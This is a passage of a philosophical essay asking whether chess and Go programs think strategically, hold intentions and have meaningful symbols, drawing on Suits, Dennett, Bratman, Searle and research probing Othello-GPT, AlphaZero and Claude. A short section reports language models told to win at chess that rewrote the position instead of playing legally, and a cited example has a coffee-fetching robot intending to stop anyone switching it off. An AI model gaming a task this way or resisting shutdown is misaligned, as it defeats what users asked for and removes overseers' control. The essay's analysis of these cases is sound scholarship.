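Lantz thinks that existing programs are stuck inside the game they play. A system that did well on ARC-AGI-3 could not be stuck in quite that way, because it would have to tell one game from another, which Lantz's blackjack card could never do. But most of the work in the test is finding out how a small world behaves, and a scientist does that without playing a game. The test also doesn't measure whether a system would mind if the rules changed halfway through, and presumably it would just work out the new ones.

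### Breaking the rules and rewriting the game

A language model that plays chess from written notation can produce an illegal move, because nothing in the network limits it to legal ones. In a chess tournament for language models on Kaggle in August 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 lost all four games to OpenAI's o3 because it couldn't produce a legal move within the permitted number of attempts. Both models are old, so the match is a poor guide to how often current models make illegal moves.

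Unlike Deep Blue, a language model can attempt illegal moves. But a model that loses track of the position and moves a piece that is no longer there is making a mistake, like a tired player who touches the wrong bishop, rather than rejecting the rules. Trying a different move after a referee program rejects the first is only weak evidence that the model accepts the rules, since it has no other way to continue. It would be better evidence if the model pointed out its own illegal move, or an opponent's illegal move that helped it, when nobody was checking.

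Some language models told to win a chess game have tampered with it instead of playing it. Ignorance of the rules is not a good explanation, because a model that rewrites a position into a winning one must know enough about chess to tell which positions are winning. Suits's distinction between winning and reaching the prelusory goal describes the behaviour better. The model has reached a position in which the opponent's king is lost, but in Suits's sense it hasn't won, because it didn't follow the rules.

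It is harder to say whether such a model rejects the rules or doesn't realise that they are supposed to bind it, because the instruction to "win" is ambiguous. A person who hears it at a chess club knows it means winning by legal moves, but a model working on a computer may treat the game as one more task in which any effective means is allowed. Suits's traveller Smith would be in a similar position if he went through B without knowing that anyone was racing. Rewriting the position would be much harder to excuse if someone had told the model plainly that only legal moves counted.

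Brewin reports the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga's suggestion that a poor sport is a bigger problem for the other players than a cheat, perhaps because the cheat respects the rules enough to hide what he is doing. A model that tampered with the position and then hid the change would show that it recognised a rule it was breaking. If it openly reported the changed position as a win, that would suggest it had missed the point of the game.

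### Three abilities

Whether a machine knows that it is playing a game depends on three abilities that can occur separately. The first is representing the rules, which means having a usable record of which moves are possible and what they do. The second is recognising that one is in a game, with a beginning, an end and a result, and that one could be doing something else. The third is caring whether the players keep to the rules. A search program can have the first ability without the other two. A small child may know that she is in a game and be furious when her brother cheats, yet have only a vague idea of the rules.

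Choosing a move for its expected effects, given what an opponent may do, clearly requires something like the first ability. A player who had no idea what a knight could do couldn't expect anything from moving it. Strategic thought doesn't seem to require the last. In *The Rules of the Game*, Suits tells a story about two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, who take up sports and break every rule they can get away with. Before a chess match, each takes an antidote in case the other tries to drug him. Ivan rearranges the pieces into checkmate and shouts that he has won. This is a diversion so that he can glue Abdul's king to the board, but Abdul has brought solvent.

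Neither general has the lusory attitude, and Haugeland would find no commitment to the rules in either. Yet each is plainly thinking about what the other will do and preparing a reply, as they had on the battlefield, where they weren't playing a game. So strategic thought in general doesn't require recognising that one is in a game either, though this recognition helps a player understand what an opponent wants.

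This weakens the awareness condition in the argument against machines. Deep Blue did not know it was in a chess match and would not have minded if the rules had changed, but neither fact proves that it wasn't thinking strategically. To prove that, someone would have to argue that its list of legal moves didn't amount to knowing what either player could do.

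## Can a game-playing machine have intentions?

Suits's two generals break every rule they can get away with, but each is still trying to beat the other. Strategic thought seems to need at least an aim, because choosing a move for its expected effects means preferring some effects to others. A player with no aim would have no reason to prefer giving checkmate to losing a rook.

Philosophers disagree about what an intention is, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about whether the same machine has intentions. One example is a simple search program that deletes its calculations after every move, waits for the opponent's reply and starts again from the new position.

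### Three accounts of intention

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that people act for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause what they do. Someone who wants fresh air and believes that opening the window will let some in has a reason to open it, but she opens it for that reason only if that desire and belief cause her to.

They also have to cause the act in the right way. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) discusses Davidson's example of a climber whose companion is hanging from his rope. The climber knows he could save himself by letting go, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. A program might fail in a similar way if a very high score crashed the software and the crash happened to print the winning move.

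When the search program works normally, its finding that a move leads to a certain position could serve as the belief, and the score of that position as the desire. The score partly functions as a desire: if an engineer doubles the value of a knight, the program will give up other things to keep its knights. But the score has no connection with anything outside chess, and there is no sign that a low one disappoints the program. Davidson would not have called it a desire, because he held that beliefs and desires come only in large, connected systems and that a creature without language has none. One can accept his account of reasons without this view, and then the program acts for a reason if a number that steers its choices is enough for a desire.

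One could in principle predict a chess computer's moves by calculating its voltages or working through its program. An opponent at the board can do neither, so she asks what a player who wanted to win and could see the position would do. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He thought that if the stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really has the beliefs and desires attributed to it. On his account there is nothing more to having them, so no one needs to find a desire inside the machine.

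In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett recalls a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description is useful because an opponent can count on chasing the queen around the board. But the program contains no statement that it should bring its queen out early. The habit could come from a scoring function that rewards mobility, since a queen in the open has more moves than one behind its own pawns.

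The intentional stance can mislead. Late in the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue made a strange rook move, and Kasparov's team looked for the deep calculation behind it. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), one of the machine's designers later explained that a bug had made it pick a move at random. Dennett could reply that one random move supports no further predictions, whereas the tendency to move the queen early appears in game after game.

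The American philosopher Michael Bratman asks for more than either of them. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that an intention settles what to do, which makes it more than a strong desire. A chess player who has decided to attack the enemy king stops weighing the attack against other plans. She looks for ways to carry it out, such as bringing a rook across, and rules out moves that would get in the way. She can change her mind, but she doesn't reconsider the attack at every move. Settling on a plan is useful to people partly because they have little time to think.

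The search program keeps no such plan. If it gives up its queen to force mate, it has to find the mate again after the opponent takes the queen. Many real programs keep search results from one move to the next, but only to save work, and a deeper search overwrites them. So the program meets Dennett's criterion for intention, meets Davidson's only if its scores count as desires, and fails Bratman's because no plan carries over.

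That failure may not matter much for strategic thought, since Bratman himself allowed that people can do things intentionally without having planned to do them. In one of his examples, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and shoots at a target in each. He knows that both games will shut down if he is about to hit both targets. He can't rationally plan to hit both, and he has no reason to plan on one rather than the other, so Bratman concludes that he intends to hit neither. Yet if he hits one, he hits it intentionally. The search program might aim at checkmate in the same way.

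Nothing about machines in general rules out plans, either. In 1988, Bratman and two AI researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack, described a design for an artificial agent that adopts plans and uses them to screen out options.

### An outcome secured in advance

Some computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to calculate whether someone intends an outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their act not affected it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if Alice's car were going to burn anyway. He therefore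 intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, although he knows that it will burn.

For the exact version, let *U* be the agent's utility, a number for how good the result is by its own standards. Let π be the policy it follows and π′ another policy it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes an outcome *O* by following π if there is a set of outcomes *Y*, which includes *O*, such that

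expected *U* under π ≤ expected *U* under π′ with *Y* fixed as it would be under π,

and no smaller set would do. In other words, once the agent has *Y* for free, the alternative is at least as good.

The full definition fixes *Y* only in certain settings, which are combinations of chance events. These must include the actual setting, and there must be no more of them than necessary. This rules out luck, so if Black's clock is going to run out whatever White plays, White doesn't intentionally cause that win.

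### Is the loss of the queen intended?

A well-known queen sacrifice makes a good test. Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind pawns on g7 and h7, with a rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and a queen on c4. White moves the queen to g8, beside the king, giving check. The knight protects the queen, so the king can't take it and the rook must. The rook now blocks the king's only way out and no longer guards f7, so the knight moves to f7 and gives checkmate.

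Suppose that *U* is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and that White could instead make a safe queen move and expect to win 70 per cent of the time. The sacrifice is worth 1 and the safe move 0.7. If White were certain to give mate anyway, the safe move would also be worth 1, so White intends the mate.

White also intends the rook to land on g8. If the rook were going to end up there whatever White did, White could play the safe move and then mate with the knight. Ward and colleagues get the same result for a robot that fetches coffee, which intends every necessary step, including getting the beans and stopping anyone from switching it off.

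White does not, however, intend to be without a queen. Suppose only that the queen were going to vanish anyway. After the alternative move, the rook would still guard f7 and a black pawn could take the knight, which is far worse than 1. Combining the queen's loss with the rook's arrival doesn't make the loss intended, because the rook's arrival is enough without it.

This answer depends on treating the rook's arrival and the queen's disappearance as two outcomes. If the model has a single outcome, "the rook takes the queen on g8", then White intends all of it. In some positions, though, a player does intend to lose her queen. If she is about to lose the game, she may give the queen away because it is the only piece she can still move. Without it she has no legal moves, and the game is a draw by stalemate. If the queen were going to disappear anyway, she wouldn't need to give it away.

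Intention also depends on which alternative a move is compared with. If White had another move that also forced mate, then compared with that move White would not intend the mate, since both moves secure it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man choosing between two jobs that pay the same, who takes the one that will impress his girlfriend. Compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, but compared with not working, he also intends to earn the money.

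Ward and colleagues also object that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition lets an agent intend something it has no power over. They imagine a program that recommends videos and scores best when the viewer falls asleep with the app running. The program can't make anyone fall asleep, but under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition it intends the viewer to do so. Ward and colleagues' newer definition avoids this result.

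### Testing for intention from outside

An engineer can read a search program's code to see how it predicts outcomes and assigns value to them. This is much harder with a trained network, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition, in which a tester guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system then behaves differently.

They apply the test to a network that had learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin in front of the network, it still went to the end of the level. By this test, it had not intended to get the coin. A network trained with coins in many different places did change course.

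Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user suggested an apple.

The test can give the wrong result when guaranteeing an outcome also changes something else. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the test, GPT-4 intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user said so.

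The test is also easy to pass. A thermostat passes because it stops heating a room that is already warm, and a lookup table for chess passes because it has a different entry for positions where the rook is already on g8. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural version covers a very broad range of systems, which makes that version close to Dennett's account. The version that requires expectations and a utility is closer to Davidson's, and the lookup table fails it.

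Neither version captures what Bratman meant by intention. Ward and colleagues say that their definition includes commitment, because a policy covers future decisions as well as the present one. But a policy can also be to search again from scratch at every move, which doesn't commit the machine to any plan.

### Whose goal is it?

Someone could accept all this and still say that the goal belongs to the programmers, just as the wish for a warm room belongs to the householder and not to the thermostat that keeps it at 20 degrees. Searle's remark in The New York Review of Books that Kasparov was really competing with engineers and programmers suggests this objection.

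However, the program's goals differed from the engineers'. The engineers wanted to win the match and presumably to please IBM, while the scoring function contained nothing about matches or IBM. When the program went after a particular pawn, nobody on the team had decided that it should. At most, its final goal came from the engineers, and it worked out the steps itself.

Dennett replies that if a machine's goals don't count because they came from outside it, ours don't count either. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagines a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century, so she has herself frozen in a capsule and builds a robot to look after it. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers she can't foresee and perhaps bargain with other robots. All its goals derive from hers, though it may take up projects she would not have chosen. Dennett compares us to this robot, because natural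 selection built us to preserve our genes.

Defenders of Searle could answer that natural selection has no goals, so we can't have borrowed ours from it, whereas a program could borrow its makers' goals. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that something made by a person with goals can't have its own. The Hungarian psychologist László Polgár set out to raise his daughters as chess prodigies, to prove that upbringing makes geniuses. His daughter Judit became the strongest woman player in history, and nobody thinks the intentions behind her moves were really László's. Dennett's reply therefore seems to defeat the argument from origins, though it doesn't prove that Deep Blue had goals.

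### Goals acquired by learning

Judit Polgár's wish to win became her own partly through years of playing. The American philosopher Fred Dretske made this kind of history central to his account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes. An engineer connected the strip to the heating because it bends this way, so what the strip indicates explains the engineer's choice. A rat, by contrast, might learn to press a lever when it hears a tone. A brain state that indicates the tone comes to control the pressing because pressing at the right time brought food. The rat's own past success made the connection, so Dretske says the rat has a reason of its own.

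Deep Blue is closer to the thermostat, because people designed its scoring function and adjusted it for the match. A self-trained network is closer to the rat. Its programmers decided that winning would count as success, but this doesn't distinguish it from the rat, which didn't choose to like food.

Dretske could not have accepted Dennett's reply as it stands. Some moths dive when they hear a bat because moths that did so survived. For Dretske, this explains why such moths exist, but it doesn't give any particular moth a reason to dive. He thinks the moth's inherited reflex is no more its own than the thermostat's wiring is the thermostat's. Oddly, his emphasis on history also implies that if someone typed random numbers into a computer and happened to produce an exact copy of a trained chess network, the copy would play the same moves but have no goals.

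In "Machine Learning, Functions and Goals" (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that supervised learning and reinforcement learning both produce systems that meet Dretske's criteria, but only reinforcement learning produces agents. In supervised learning, a network sees examples with the right answers and learns to give a better output for each input. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards, and its outputs affect the inputs it gets next, so it can learn to do something now for the sake of a later reward. In a later paper, "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency", Butlin adds that a reinforcement learner that also searches ahead, using a model of its environment, can act for reasons.

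AlphaGo, which both learned from its own games and searched ahead, seems to meet this higher standard. In Butlin's view, a language model that has only learned to continue text is not even an agent, though developers now usually train language models with reinforcement learning too.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Learning to continue text may still produce something like an aim. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found internal activity for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected to show that the model didn't plan ahead, but wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

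To test whether this activity caused the model's choice of word, the researchers altered it. When they removed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* that they also injected words into 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70 per cent of the time. He adds that the researchers found activity for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some of it or because the model doesn't always plan.

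In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it represents a goal word and that representation has two effects. It has to cause the model to produce the word later, which they call forward planning, and it has to shape the words in between so that they lead up to the goal, which they call backward planning. For example, to choose "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model needs to already represent "accountant".

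Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" where it should. Switching off its activity for words like "accountant" made it worse at using "an" correctly.

Couplets were harder for these models. Changing the activity that represented a rhyme at the end of the first line could change the rhyme in the second, so the larger models did plan forward. But the words in between suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. The larger models mostly began the second line with little planned, detected when it was nearly over, and then retrieved the rhyme sound from the earlier text.

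It remains unclear how many models do what Claude did. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used a stricter test on three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, they could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced this activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This had a large effect only on Gemma-3-27B, which switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of lines. The other models kept using the rhyming word itself, and the information at the line break had almost no effect on their rhymes.

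Jacopin found no plan at the line break in models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all the activity there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left it alone. He thinks this limits where Anthropic's result applies but doesn't refute it. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the whole experiment, because the model and the tools are private. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models, and they suspect that reinforcement learning encourages it, because the model then has to continue from words it wrote itself.

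The evidence for Claude goes beyond what Dennett requires. We can predict the line by assuming that Claude is aiming for "rabbit", but researchers also found an internal state that represents the ending and showed that changing it changes the words that lead there. Davidson's account requires a cause of this kind, although one can still doubt that the state is a desire.

The result also supports part of Bratman's account. The search program discards its calculations, but a language model keeps the internal values it computed at earlier words, so a choice made at the line break can restrict the rest of the line. The experiments did not test whether Claude sticks to its choice. Researchers could test this by making a slightly better ending available when the model is halfway to "rabbit" and seeing whether it switches. A player with a plan in Bratman's sense would usually keep the original ending.

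## Do the symbols stand for anything to the machine?

A machine might aim at checkmate without knowing that it was playing chess. Searle remarked that Deep Blue's symbols could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. In The New York Review of Books, he also denied that the machine was even thinking about numbers, arguing that it had no way of knowing that some of its symbols represented numerical values.

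### Noughts and crosses with numbers

Another game shows what is needed for the same symbols to represent something else. In number scrabble, which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon discussed in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, two players take turns picking a number from 1 to 9, and each number can be picked only once. The first player to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins.

Suppose Ann starts with 5 and Bob takes 7. Ann takes 6 and could win next with 4, so Bob takes 4. Ann then takes 8. She can now win with 1, because 6 + 8 + 1 = 15, or with 2, because 5 + 8 + 2 = 15. Bob can take only one of them.

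The nine numbers also fit into a magic square, a grid in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

There are eight ways to make 15 from three different numbers from 1 to 9, and they are the eight lines of this grid. Number scrabble is therefore noughts and crosses in another notation. Ann took the centre and two corners, which left her with two open lines.

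If Ann has never seen the grid, the natural answer is that she is playing number scrabble. But somebody who knew only noughts and crosses could mark her picks on a grid and see a competent player. Her reason for taking 8, that Bob could then block only one of two threats, is good in either game. She can think strategically without knowing every game her symbols would fit.

Searle could accept this and point out that Ann at least knows that her symbols are numbers. But the example also shows that his remark about baseball allows too many interpretations. Number scrabble can be interpreted as noughts and crosses because every legal pick matches a legal mark and every win in one game is a win in the other. Chess and baseball don't match in this way. Somebody could label Deep Blue's symbol for a knight move "home run", but the program's calculations would make no sense as calculations about baseball.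 Dance steps might fit if a choreographer matched each step to a chess move, but then the dancers would be performing a game of chess. The way a chess program uses its symbols rules out almost every interpretation except those with the same structure as chess.

### A dictionary in an unknown language

Searle's complaint has a more general form, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead to more characters, and the learner would never get from the characters to what they mean. A computer that has only symbols seems to be in the same position.

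Harnad thought that symbols could get their meaning through the senses. A system might first learn to sort what it sees into categories, such as horses and striped things. The names of these categories would then be connected to the world, and the system could use them to learn new words from descriptions. If it were told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise the first zebra it saw.

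Some of Searle's critics had already proposed something similar, which philosophers call the robot reply. They suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it could connect the word for a hamburger with hamburgers. Searle answered that this concedes his main point, because it adds causal connections with the world to the program. He also imagined his man working inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more meaningless symbols, and he doesn't know that the symbols he sends out move the robot's arms.

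Searle is right about the concession, but the man's ignorance proves no more here than in the original room. Lyre compares the answer to the idea of a homunculus, a little person inside the head who has to understand things before the whole person can.

It is also unclear what a robot body would add in chess. A program with a camera and an arm can connect its symbol for a knight with a piece of carved wood. But grandmasters can play blindfold, calling out their moves in notation, and nobody thinks they understand the game less when they can't see the pieces.

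### A knight does not refer to anything

The grandmasters manage because a chess piece has a different kind of meaning from most words. In *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, Lyre distinguishes meaning as functional role from meaning as reference. The functional role of a knight is what it can do under the rules, and its shape matters only because players have to tell it from the other pieces. If a knight goes missing and the players use a bottle top instead, the bottle top is the knight. The word "tree", by contrast, refers to trees, and the rules of grammar don't determine this.

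The symbol grounding problem is mainly about how symbols refer to things, so it is a weaker objection to machines that play chess or Go than to machines that talk about the weather. A person who knew how "tree" combines with other words but had never connected it with any trees would be missing most of its meaning, but someone who knows everything a knight can do in a game of chess isn't missing anything about chess knights.

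Lyre also applies the distinction to DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock bricks out of a wall. DQN received only the pixels on the screen and had never had contact with a real ball, but it learned to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. Lyre suggests that DQN may have learned to recognise stable patterns of pixels and connect them with regular behaviour. If so, it would have a concept of a ball in the functional sense, and that might be all the game requires.

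Searle would answer that relations between meaningless symbols are still meaningless. This is plausible when symbols are supposed to refer to things in the world. But in chess it is hard to say what is missing, since knowing that knights were once soldiers on horseback doesn't help Kasparov decide where to put one.

### Does AlphaGo play Go?

Lyre's answer to his title question depends on which account of meaning one accepts. He denies that Deep Blue really plays chess, because it only manipulates symbols by rules and calculates where people rely on intuition they have trained themselves. He is more favourable to AlphaGo. Go stones refer to nothing, so their functional roles seem to supply everything essential to their meaning in the game.

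Later in the paper, however, Lyre considers Wittgenstein's view that rules and meanings exist only within a public practice. Wittgenstein imagined a god who creates an exact copy of part of England, which exists for two minutes in a wilderness. One of its inhabitants does just what an English mathematician does when calculating. Lyre takes Wittgenstein to mean that this man isn't calculating, because no practice of mathematics surrounds him. By the same standard, Lyre says, AlphaGo doesn't play Go, because it doesn't share in the practice of the game.

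He calls these ideas radical and controversial, and the paper ends with a set of scales instead of a single verdict. AlphaGo is far above Deep Blue on the scale for self-learning, but neither program's grounding goes beyond the functional roles of the pieces.

That last judgement weakens Lyre's case against Deep Blue. If pieces need only functional roles to have meaning in a game, and Deep Blue's symbols have those roles, then its inability to learn doesn't make its symbols meaningless. The case against AlphaGo is not conclusive either. Lee Sedol played it under tournament conditions, and professionals have studied its moves ever since, so it has at least some place in the practice of Go. And if a god created a copy of Kasparov in the middle of a game, and the copy existed for only two minutes, it would surely be trying to find a good move, whether or not Wittgenstein would call the game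 chess.

### A board worked out from lists of moves

An engineer can learn each symbol's role in Deep Blue by reading the code. Nobody writes such roles into a trained network, so researchers need experiments to find out whether its internal values stand for anything. The best-known experiments use Othello, a game played with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place a disc so that a line of her opponent's discs lies between it and another of her own, and she then flips the discs in between.

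In "Emergent World Representations" (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, one for each move. The lists did not include the layout of the board, which player had made each move or which discs had turned over. To the network, the names of the squares were just 60 symbols, as meaningless as those in the chess room. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01 per cent. Memory could not explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still almost never made an illegal move in those games.

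The researchers looked for a board inside the network using probes, which are small programs that each learn to read one piece of information from a network's internal values. They recorded the values at many points in many games and labelled each record with a fact about the board, such as "there is a black disc on f5". They trained the probes on some of the records and tested them on the rest. The best probes misread a square only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for probes trained on a network with random weights.

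A successful probe shows only that the network's values are correlated with the board. The network might not use this information, much as a doctor can tell a person's age from an X-ray although the person doesn't use their bones to remember it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues adjusted the values until the probe's output showed one disc changed from black to white, or the reverse, and then let the network predict the next move.

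If the network was using this internal board, its predictions should have changed to the moves that were legal on the edited board, and they did. They contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. Editing worked just as well for boards that could never arise in a legal game. The network couldn't have learned which moves to predict for those boards by copying its training data, so this is strong evidence that its predictions depended on the internal board.

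Li and colleagues needed fairly complicated probes because simpler ones did badly. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found the reason later in 2023. The simple probes had been trained to tell black discs from white, but the network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Simple probes trained to tell "mine" from "yours" were almost always right. The researchers could also change the network's record of the board just by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its values. The earlier researchers had been using a different notation from the network's, like someone who looks for lines in Ann's sums.

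These experiments show that a network can start with arbitrary symbols and develop internal states that function as discs on a board. They don't show that Othello-GPT knows it is playing Othello rather than another game with the same structure, but Ann's moves don't show which game she is playing either.

### Chess concepts

The result also holds for chess. In 2024 Adam Karvonen trained a language model on the notation of millions of chess games and found that he could use simple probes to read the contents of the squares from inside the model. He could also change the model's moves by removing a piece from its internal board. The model had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which affects the moves they make. When Karvonen strengthened the signal for high skill, the model won up to 2.6 times as many games.

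DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, receives the locations of the pieces as input. In "Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for a wide range of more abstract human concepts in the network, such as material advantage, king safety and the threat of mate, at different stages of training. As the network improved, the probes could detect many of these concepts, although nobody had taught it any of them. The values it placed on the pieces also came to resemble those in beginners' books.

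McGrath and colleagues mostly measured correlations, so their study is weaker evidence that a network uses the concepts found in it than the Othello experiments are. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were rare in human games and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters studied these positions together with AlphaZero's moves, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind. The ideas the grandmasters learned were about chess, so it would be odd to deny that the same ideas were about chess in AlphaZero.

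### A board made of patches

Other researchers doubt that networks like Othello-GPT have anything as orderly as a board. Keyon Vafa and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that if two lists of moves lead to the same position, a network should treat the same moves as legal after both. A network trained on random Othello games passed this test. One trained on championship games failed, although nearly every move it predicted was legal.

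They found a similar problem in networks trained on taxi routes through New York. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the map implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, the share of valid routes fell to 67 per cent.

According to "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, the Othello network seems to work out its board using many narrow rules instead of a general method for turning discs over. One rule might be that if a player has just played on a4, and b4 and c4 are occupied, then b4, c4 and d4 probably belong to that player. Each rule is unreliable, but together they are nearly always right.

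Later work has not settled the matter. In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar layouts of the board, which makes it unlikely that Li's result was a peculiarity of one network. In the same year, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they tended to allow the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to have learned little more about the board than they needed to predict the next move.

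A patchwork of rules can still represent a board. The LessWrong post accepts that Othello-GPT has an internal board and disputes only that it has a neat way of updating that board. People's knowledge of a game is uneven too. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed in 1973 that chess masters remember real positions far better than beginners do, but lose almost all of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A master can still work out which moves are legal in a random position by going back to the rules. A network that has only the patchwork has no general rules to go back to, so its symbols may stop standing for anything definite once a game becomes strange enough.

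### Information that a player can report

Even a perfect internal representation of the board would not show that a machine was aware of it, because the human brain also represents many things that people aren't aware of. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain is adjusting her posture and turning curves on a screen into words. She can't observe most of this work, but she can describe a picture in her mind and use it to make a plan.

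Ned Block, who invented the conversation table, introduced two terms in 1995 that help describe the difference. Information is access conscious if a person can use it freely in reasoning, speech and action. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when tasting coffee. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain have blindsight. They say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can correctly guess the position of an object there much more often than chance. Their brains represent the object's position, but they are not aware of seeing it.

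Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division in Anthropic's Claude models. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read.

The researchers first looked for the words the model was ready to produce. For each word in its vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the model's internal values would affect its chances of producing that word, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to get a pattern of values for each word. When the pattern for "spider" is active, the model is ready to produce "spider", though it may never do so.

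They then swapped these patterns to see what the model used them for. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but its pattern was active inside the model. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 problems of this kind, swaps produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70 per cent of the time.

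The swaps did not affect every task. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. It evidently used other information about the language to continue the passage, but not to answer the question.

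Another experiment compared the patterns that let the model report a concept with the rest of its internal representation of that concept. These patterns accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the representation, but they had much more effect on the model's answers. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Changing the patterns to match a different item put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the researchers changed the rest of the representation instead.

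The same method could help researchers find out what information a language model has about a game. Suppose a model moves its queen away from a knight's attack. Researchers could replace the pattern for "knight" with the one for "bishop" and ask the model what had been attacking the queen. If the answer changed but the model still chose sensible moves against a knight, its play would rely on information it couldn't report. If its choice of move changed as well, the model would be using the same information to play and to explain its moves.

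The method finds only concepts that the model can express as a single word or part of a word, and it doesn't show how those concepts fit together. In chess, if it finds "knight", "queen" and "attack", we still don't know which piece is attacking which. Gurnee and colleagues also can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the reportable patterns.

Anthropic's researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the research, and in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) they disagree about what the results mean. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, hold that being conscious of something just means that it is available throughout the system. They expect that once scientists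 understand this well enough, experience will no longer seem to be a separate problem. They still see large differences between Claude and people, including that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events.

In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models to come from research into their inner workings. But they distinguish between the two kinds of consciousness and remain very uncertain whether such models have experiences. Their caution seems right. The swaps show that some information in the model is available for both reasoning and report, but this is evidence about experience only if one already accepts a theory that connects such availability to experience.

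### Does meaning depend on consciousness?

Searle would not have accepted any of this as evidence that the symbols mean something to the machine. He wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that he could easily program his computer to print "I am conscious", and that this would have nothing to do with whether it was. The swaps are better evidence than a printed sentence, because they show some of what produces the model's answers. But Searle's deeper objection, which he argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), was that a state can be about something in its own right only if it is conscious or could become conscious.

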